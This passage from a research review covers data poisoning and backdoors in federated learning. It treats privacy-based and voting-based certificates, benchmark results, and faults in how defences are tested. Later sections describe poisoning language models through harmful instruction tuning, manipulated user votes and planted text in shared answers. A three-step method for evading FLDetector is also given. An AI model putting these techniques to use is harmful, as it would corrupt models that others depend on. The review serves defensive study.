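Differential privacy limits how much any one record, including a poisoned one, can affect a randomised learner's output. In the simplest form of differential privacy, a learner has privacy loss q if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^q. The outcome could be "the model mislabels this image" or "the backdoor works". Changing k records multiplies the probability by at most e^(kq).

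The protection therefore weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records. Suppose training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful outcome. The table shows the highest possible chance after an attack.

| Poisoned records | Privacy loss 0.1 | Privacy loss 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No guarantee |
| 50 | 15% | No guarantee |

Even a privacy loss of 1 can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in Solanki and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Common methods such as DP-SGD use a weaker definition of differential privacy that allows a small additional probability of failure, which makes the bound somewhat worse.

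The usual definition compares two fixed datasets, so it covers only a static attacker. Bounding each step separately extends it to an adaptive one. Suppose the learner uses each example in a single update and adds fresh noise every time. At a poisoned step, the noise ensures that replacing the clean example multiplies the probability of any next model by at most e^q, regardless of the current model or what the attacker sends. At a clean step, the factor is 1. Multiplying the factors over the whole run gives e^(kq) again, even if the attacker chooses each of its k examples after seeing the latest model. Privacy proofs that also rely on a secret random choice of records need a separate check, because the attacker might be able to observe that choice.

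Larger batches need less noise. Suppose the mean-estimation learner forces every number into the range from −10 to 10 and adds Laplace noise. If it updates on one number at a time, limiting the privacy loss to 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 280. If it averages 1,000 numbers before each update, a standard deviation of about 0.28 is enough.

In federated learning, the server can treat everything a client sends in a round as one record. Applying DP-SGD's clipping and noise to whole client updates limits gradient attacks as well as data poisoning. Here k is the number of malicious clients. A client that takes part in many rounds affects many updates, so its privacy losses add up. Chulin Xie and colleagues linked client privacy to certified robustness in 2022. Sosnin and colleagues describe the resulting guarantees as statistical and limited to some poisoning settings.

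Differential privacy gives more useful bounds against a few poisoned records than against a constant poisoned share. With a share of 5%, the number of poisoned records keeps growing with the stream, so e^(kq) eventually becomes too large to give a useful bound. The ceiling of 0.71 for the mean-estimation learner holds even if the poisoning never stops.

### Voting among separately trained models

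A server can also limit an attacker by keeping most of its models out of the attacker's reach. Suppose it divides 1,000 clients into 100 groups of ten, trains a separate model with each group, and classifies each input by a vote among the models. Twenty malicious clients can corrupt at most 20 models. Each corrupted model could switch its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, cutting the lead by two, so the attacker cannot change the result if the lead is more than 40 votes.

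Cao, Jia and Gong proposed a version for federated learning in 2021 in which the groups are random and can overlap. If there are N clients, m of them malicious, and each group has s members, the share of all possible groups with at least one malicious member is

1 − C(N−m, s)/C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s clients from N. With N = 1,000, m = 20 and s = 10, the share is about 18%. A prediction is therefore safe if the leading class is more than about 37 percentage points ahead.

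This argument covers adaptive attackers and gradient attacks. It assumes that the attacker fully controls every group with a malicious member, so what the attacker sees or sends there doesn't matter. The other groups train only on honest updates, and the attacker can't affect them. This holds only if the groups train completely separately, with no model shared between them. The limit of m must also apply to the whole of training, because an attacker who moved from client to client, as in Dorfman and colleagues' setting, could eventually corrupt most of the groups.

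There are too many possible groups to train a model for each, so the server uses a random sample of groups to estimate the vote shares. An attacker that learned the sampled groups before choosing which clients to compromise could pick clients that appear in unusually many of them.

Dividing the clients leaves each model with little data to learn from. A group of ten phones may not have enough to train a useful model, and ten organisations that each hold different kinds of data can hardly be divided. The server also has to train, store and run every model. Sosnin and colleagues used MNIST with flipped labels to compare their intervals with a voting method that divides records instead of clients. The voting method needed 3,000 models, but its guarantee was at least as good as the intervals' at every budget.

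Random sampling also works with records and can be combined with noise. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train on random subsets of the data and add noise to the features, labels and test inputs. Their framework can certify against an attacker who alters a limited number of training examples by limited amounts and adds a trigger at test time. Such guarantees usually compare training on a clean dataset with training on a poisoned one. As with differential privacy, extending them to an attacker who reacts during training would require an additional argument.

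Voting over records can also lose its guarantee when data keep arriving. If the server assigns each new record to a group at random and 5% of the records are poisoned, every group eventually receives some poison. If the server assigns clients to groups instead, each malicious client stays in the groups where it started, however many poisoned examples it sends.

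## What federated experiments show and how far to trust them

Most certificates cover small models or require the server to split clients into groups with little data each. For larger federated systems, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers simulate both the honest clients and the attacker. Reported damage ranges from total collapse to no measurable effect, largely because the simulations assume very different attackers and shares of malicious clients.

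### Label flipping among fifty clients

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested an attack that needs no expertise. Each malicious client relabels all its examples of one class as another, such as dogs as cats, and then runs the ordinary training software. The attacker can't see the model and doesn't change the data again, so the attack is static.

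The simulation had 50 clients, and the server picked five of them in each of 200 rounds. Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs in CIFAR-10. The table shows how far that figure fell under attack, averaged over ten runs.

| Malicious clients | Fall in dogs recognised, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 30% | 50 |
| 40% | 69 |

When 40% of clients were malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

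The proportion of malicious clients in the whole population understates their proportion in some rounds. If 20 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random each round, malicious clients are the majority in about 31% of rounds, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can protect those rounds.

Tolpegin and colleagues also found that the model could still converge accurately if the poisoning stopped early, and that attacks in later rounds did the most harm. They proposed a defence that reduces each client's update to a few numbers and looks for separate groups. It clearly separated malicious from honest clients when 2% to 20% of clients were malicious, but these attackers knew nothing about the defence.

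### How many clients an attacker could control

A share of 20% is only ten clients in a simulation like this one. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that leading attack papers assumed up to 25% malicious clients, and defence papers up to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, 25% is 250 million phones.

Based on surveys and discussions among experts, they propose much lower limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for gradient attacks. The limit for gradient attacks is lower because the attacker has to break into each device. They estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, so buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep its software compatible with the app, and a team that could do all this might earn more by stealing passwords.

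Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. The table shows the accuracy they reported when the server took a plain average of the clients' updates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters sorted by writer, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Gradient attack, 0.01% of clients |
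|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain. Those in this row come from the paper's introduction, but in the results section the losses are about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for the gradient attack.

With any of three defences in place, neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point at these shares of malicious clients. Norm bounding, which shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length, did as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, which take more computation. A longer experiment tested whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed, using a gradient attack with 0.1% malicious clients for 5,000 rounds. The attack had no effect with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it lowered accuracy by less than 5 points with norm bounding.

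#### Why data poisoning was weak

Part of the reason is that real examples can't produce every gradient. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, whatever data the attacker chooses, but a gradient attacker can send any value.

A data poisoner can partly get round this by training on more poisoned examples, which adds local steps and produces a longer update. In the main tests, a malicious client had 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples, while honest clients averaged about 20 in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average a realistic maximum. At that size, they report, data poisoning did negligible harm even when 10% of clients were malicious. A server could therefore get a lot of protection by limiting how many examples each client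 trains on. The limit only works if the attacker can't change the software that enforces it, so it doesn't stop gradient attacks.

#### Why the plain average looks safer than it is

The plain average looks better against gradient attacks partly because the study reports the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. The attacker multiplied its vector by as much as 10²⁰, so the first malicious client the server selected could destroy the model. If that happened in round 300, the reported accuracy would still be the best from the first 299 rounds.

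The other is the number of clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50, it selects at least one malicious client in about 0.5% of rounds. Avent and colleagues report that some real systems use up to 5,000 phones per round, which would raise the figure to about 39%. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found that selecting more clients made gradient attacks on the plain average stronger.

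There is therefore much better evidence that a plain average is adequate against data poisoning than against gradient attacks. Since norm bounding takes about as much computation as averaging, an operator has little reason to skip it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning was completely ineffective against groups of organisations such as banks and hospitals, even with plain averaging. They considered poison that reaches an organisation through the people whose data it collects. They dismiss gradient attacks as unlikely in this setting because the members are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software. That judgement is about incentives, and it wouldn't hold for a group with a member that was willing to cheat or had been hacked for a long time.

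### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

Researchers usually test a new defence on their own choice of attacks and data, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In the 2025 *SoK* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with data spread evenly or unevenly among the clients and one or several training steps per round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round, which is closer to training across a group of hospitals than across a population of phones.

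The table shows accuracy on MNIST, averaged over eight gradient attacks. DnC is a defence that finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates farthest along it.

| Defence | One step, even data | One step, uneven data | Several steps, even data | Several steps, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71% | 47% | 75% | 57% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% | 72% | 46% |
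| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 75% | 49% |
| Median | 92% | 52% | 86% | 60% |
| DnC | 95% | 66% | 98% | 75% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 93% | 91% |

Krum and the trimmed mean did no better than the plain mean on average, and sometimes did worse. Uneven data made every defence in the table less accurate, as the theory of heterogeneity predicts. This effect was clearest under the Min-Max attack, which keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. With one step per round, the defences' average accuracy under this attack was 87% on even data and 28% on uneven data.

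FLTrust was the only one of the 17 that stayed around 80% with uneven data, but its trusted dataset came from the same distribution as the clients' data. A real server might not have such data, and the children's hospital in the earlier example would be worse off than these figures suggest.

Gradient attacks generally did more damage when clients took one local step per round. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small deviations have more chances to build up when updates are more frequent. Most targeted attacks worked better with several local steps, which let a client train the backdoor into its model without losing much ordinary accuracy.

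#### No defence was best at everything

FLTrust did much worse against backdoors on CIFAR-10. Averaged over seven targeted attacks, the attacker got its chosen answer 46% of the time with FLTrust, compared with 58% for the plain mean and 9% for Multi-Krum. An operator who chose a defence using only the gradient-attack results would leave the model open to backdoors.

Zhang and colleagues group all seven attacks as data poisoning, but five of them also change the client's training or its update. Only label flipping and BadNets, which adds a trigger to images and changes their labels, change just the data. BadNets was nonetheless the most successful attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its triggers worked 74% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images was less than 2 points lower than without an attack.

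#### Why crude attacks scored well

Sending random noise was one of the most damaging gradient attacks on CIFAR-10. It lowered average accuracy from 71% to 50%, while the "Little is Enough" attack lowered it only to 70%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the published formula for the size of that attack's shift gave values too small for this dataset, so the attack needed tuning by hand.

These averages also include defences that are bad at removing obvious outliers. Random noise does enormous damage against those defences but may do little against the others. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses would choose the best attack against it, so the average over 17 defences doesn't indicate how much damage that attacker could do. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over attacks, so they don't describe the worst case either.

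In a smaller test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share from 10% to 48% of 50 clients. Accuracy fell by 15% under random noise, 35% when the attacker reversed the sign of its updates, and 31% under the Fang attack. Even 10% is 100 times the maximum share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning on phones.

### Six faults in how researchers test defences

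*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on federated defences and found six common faults in their experiments. The last column of the table shows how each fault can make a defence look better than it is.

| Fault | How common | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% use only MNIST | The attack might have done little harm without the defence |
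| Clients with similar data | About 50% | Honest updates are close together, so malicious ones stand out |
| Slow training methods | About 40% take one step per round | The attack has longer to do damage, so the defence has more to repair |
| Small systems | Only 24% simulate large populations of devices | The defence may need data or records that a server for phones can't get |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | A stronger attack might get past the defence |
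| No results for individual clients | 96% | A good average can hide clients for whom the model works badly |

To measure the effects, Khan and colleagues retested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. They used gradient attacks and made 20% of the clients malicious, except when they were studying the malicious share itself.

#### The trimmed mean

When clients took several local steps and the trimmed mean protected the model, the Fang attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by only one or two points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by as much as 50 points. Someone who tested only on MNIST would conclude that the trimmed mean was a good defense.

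Results also depend on how researchers divide the data among clients. Khan and colleagues compared two common methods on Fashion-MNIST. One puts clients into groups and gives everyone in a group nearly the same mix of classes, so the honest updates form tight clusters. The other draws a separate random mix for each client, which they found closer to real federated data. With the second method, making the clients as different as possible lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% when there was no attack, and from 80% to 59% under the Fang attack. A stronger attack, which recalculates its direction from the data in every round, lowered accuracy to 51%.

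#### FLDetector

FLDetector looks for malicious clients by comparing clients' updates with its predictions. In tests with slightly altered images or labels, it caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and removed no honest ones. It caught none on FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting, because the honest updates varied so much that the malicious ones didn't stand out.

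Khan and colleagues then designed an attack for this defence:

1. The malicious client makes the same prediction of its next update as the server does, using its last update and the change in the shared model.
2. It works out how far clients' real updates usually are from their predictions.
3. It sends the predicted update plus a harmful vector of about that length.

At least some malicious clients escaped detection in 30 of the 32 settings tested. In one MNIST setting with 20% malicious clients, FLDetector missed all of them and removed 45% of the honest clients. This was worse than using no detector, because removing honest clients raised the malicious share of the remaining clients from 20% to about 31%.

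This attacker knows the defence and reacts to training, since its prediction depends on the latest change in the model. The original tests of FLDetector did not indicate how badly it would perform against such an attacker.

#### FedRecover

FedRecover is designed to repair a model after the server has identified the malicious clients. The server stores every update during the original training, then uses these records to estimate what the honest clients would have sent if the attackers had never taken part. It requests real updates from the clients only occasionally.

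On MNIST, FedRecover raised accuracy after an attack from 80% to 91%, close to the 92% reached without an attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 points less accurate than models that had not been attacked. Khan and colleagues retrained a model from scratch with only the honest clients, and it reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for FedRecover with the same number of real updates. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of storage for one MNIST run.

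Much of the defense's apparent value came from slow training. In the original tests, clients took one step per round for 2,000 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When clients took several local steps per round, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds and the attack lowered it only to 96%, so the defense had little lost accuracy to recover.

FedRecover also depends on correctly identifying the malicious clients. If the server misses 30% of them and wrongly excludes 30% of the honest ones, the repaired model reaches 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack.

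#### Averages that hide failures

Khan and colleagues also showed that overall accuracy can make a model look more robust than it is. They removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one and repeated an attack on the trimmed mean. The model still did fairly well on the one large class, which raised overall accuracy under attack to 48%, compared with 43% with the full dataset. The average of the ten classes' separate accuracies was only 27%.

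### A defence that checks six things at once

The attack on FLDetector worked because the attacker had only one measurement to imitate. Krauß and Dmitrienko designed an attacker that got past nine existing defences by adjusting to several checks together. In response, they developed MESAS, a defence that applies six measurements to each client's update in turn. They chose measurements that affect each other, so that an attacker who makes one look normal should disturb another.

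MESAS uses statistical tests instead of fixed limits to decide whether the updates in a round look unusual. This should let it keep all the clients when there is no attack, and help it tell a backdoor apart from unusual but honest data. It assumes that most clients in every round are honest.

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS against nine backdoor attacks on three datasets, including cases where some clients had no examples of certain classes. Their attacker could also copy selected parameters from an honestly trained model. They report that MESAS consistently detected even this attacker and added 24 seconds of computation on average.

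This is a harder test than most defences have faced, but the same two researchers designed both the attack and the defence. Their own optimisation failed to satisfy all six checks, but they haven't proved that no attacker could. They also counted a backdoor as successful only if it worked on more than 60% of inputs with the trigger. An attacker willing to accept a less reliable backdoor might pass the checks more easily.

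### Which attackers react to the model

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about adaptive data poisoning, because they test either data poisoners who follow a fixed procedure or attackers who manipulate gradients and adapt in every round.

| Experiment | What the attacker supplies | Does it react to the current model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | Flipped labels | No |
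| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | Flipped labels, sometimes chosen with a substitute model | No |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, gradient attack | A vector that increases the current model's loss | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, label flipping and BadNets | Flipped labels or images with a fixed trigger | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, gradient attacks | Vectors, many of them based on the honest updates in that round | Yes, except for random noise |
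| Khan and colleagues, attack on FLDetector | The predicted update plus a harmful vector | Yes |

Comparing the two groups does not show that reacting makes attacks stronger, because the attackers who react can also send any vector they like.

Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive data poisoning. They argue that a person who controls only a phone's data can't see the model in training, because the phone uses a different model for its predictions. An attacker who has broken into the phone and can see the model in training might as well use the stronger gradient attack. If both points hold, nobody would have a reason to use adaptive data poisoning in such a system.

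The argument is convincing for phone keyboards, but it doesn't cover every setting. If clients have to prove that their updates come from valid data, as Boudou and colleagues suggest, an attacker who can read the model may be unable to send an arbitrary vector. Hospitals in a group may be able to read every version of the model but unable to change the software they run. In systems that learn from feedback, users see the current model's answers all the time.

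A few published attacks use the shared model to choose poisoned data. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes PoisonGAN, in which the attacker uses the shared model to generate poisoned examples and doesn't need other clients' data. In another attack, the attacker uses the shared model to find two classes that the model treats as similar, because swapping their labels is more likely to succeed.

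Of the experiments covered so far, Peng and colleagues' test of label flipping comes closest to directly comparing static and adaptive attackers. But the two attackers also used different false labels, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference in their results came from watching the model.

### Language models

Almost all the experiments so far used small image classifiers. Khan and colleagues found the same bias in the 50 papers they reviewed, so they added a test on text from the programming website Stack Overflow. The test had 342,477 users as clients, with 50 taking part in each of 1,500 rounds. The model was a small recurrent network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, far simpler than a modern chatbot.

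The Fang attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious but had no effect below 2%, even though the server used a plain average. At 1%, about 40% of rounds would include a malicious client, so the attack can't have failed just because the server rarely selected attackers.

This doesn't show that the plain average is safe at that share, because longer vectors might have done more damage. The server also used Adam to apply the combined update, and Adam reduces the effect of unusually large gradients. By Khan and colleagues' own standard, a convincing test would need an attack designed for this server.

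#### Fine-tuning with harmful answers

In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train a large language model to follow instructions, each using its own examples of requests and answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2024) studies malicious clients that train on automatically generated examples of harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The attackers need to control only their own data, and they don't have to react to the model.

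In experiments by Ye and colleagues, malicious clients that trained a model to answer harmful requests could reduce its rate of safe answers by 70%. Existing federated defences recovered at most 4 percentage points. One likely reason is that these defences flag unusual updates, and the malicious updates may look ordinary because they still teach the model to follow instructions. Having the server fine-tune the finished model on generated examples of safe behaviour recovered up to 69 points, and this doesn't require identifying the malicious clients.

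#### Votes from a single user

An attacker may not need to write the training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack by one user who can only type prompts and vote on the answers. The user asks the model to choose at random between an ordinary answer and one with planted content, then upvotes the planted answer or downvotes the ordinary one, whichever the model gives. If the developer later trains the model to favour answers that users liked, the planted content becomes more likely in other users' conversations.

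In the experiments, this method added invented facts, made the model write code with security flaws and spread false financial news. The attacker does respond to the model, because the votes depend on what the current model writes. But the training happens after the voting, and the results don't show what a user could gain by following the model through successive versions. This setting is close to the one that led Bose and colleagues to study adaptive attackers, and the attacker can see how the current model behaves, which a phone user can't.

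#### Planted text in shared answers

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies a form of reinforcement learning in which several participants train language models together by exchanging answers as text. For each question, the method compares a group of answers and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Every word in an answer gets the same credit, so an attacker can plant text in a correct solution to a maths problem, and the other participants' models learn the planted text along with the solution.

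The attack worked up to 100% of the time on maths and coding tasks, after as few as 50 training steps. It is data poisoning, because the attacker supplies only text. The attacker doesn't need to know the other participants' parameters or react to the model. Two proposed defences, one for participants with the same model and one for participants with different models, stopped up to 100% of attacks. These are all best-case laboratory results. Like FLDetector, the defences would need further tests against attackers who know how they work.

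### Evidence from deployed systems

All the attacks in this section took place in simulations or on models the researchers controlled. The incidents NIST lists involved companies that collected data centrally, so they don't show how well a federated system resists such attacks.

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that federated applications had used only one aggregation rule in practice, the plain average. If that is still true, the robust rules tested in these papers have little or no record in real use.

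The lack of reported attacks on deployed federated systems is weak evidence that none have happened. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attack may hold a model to 78% to 82% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, and the company may assume that this is the best it can do. The company has no unpoisoned model for comparison and can't inspect the training data, which stay with the clients.
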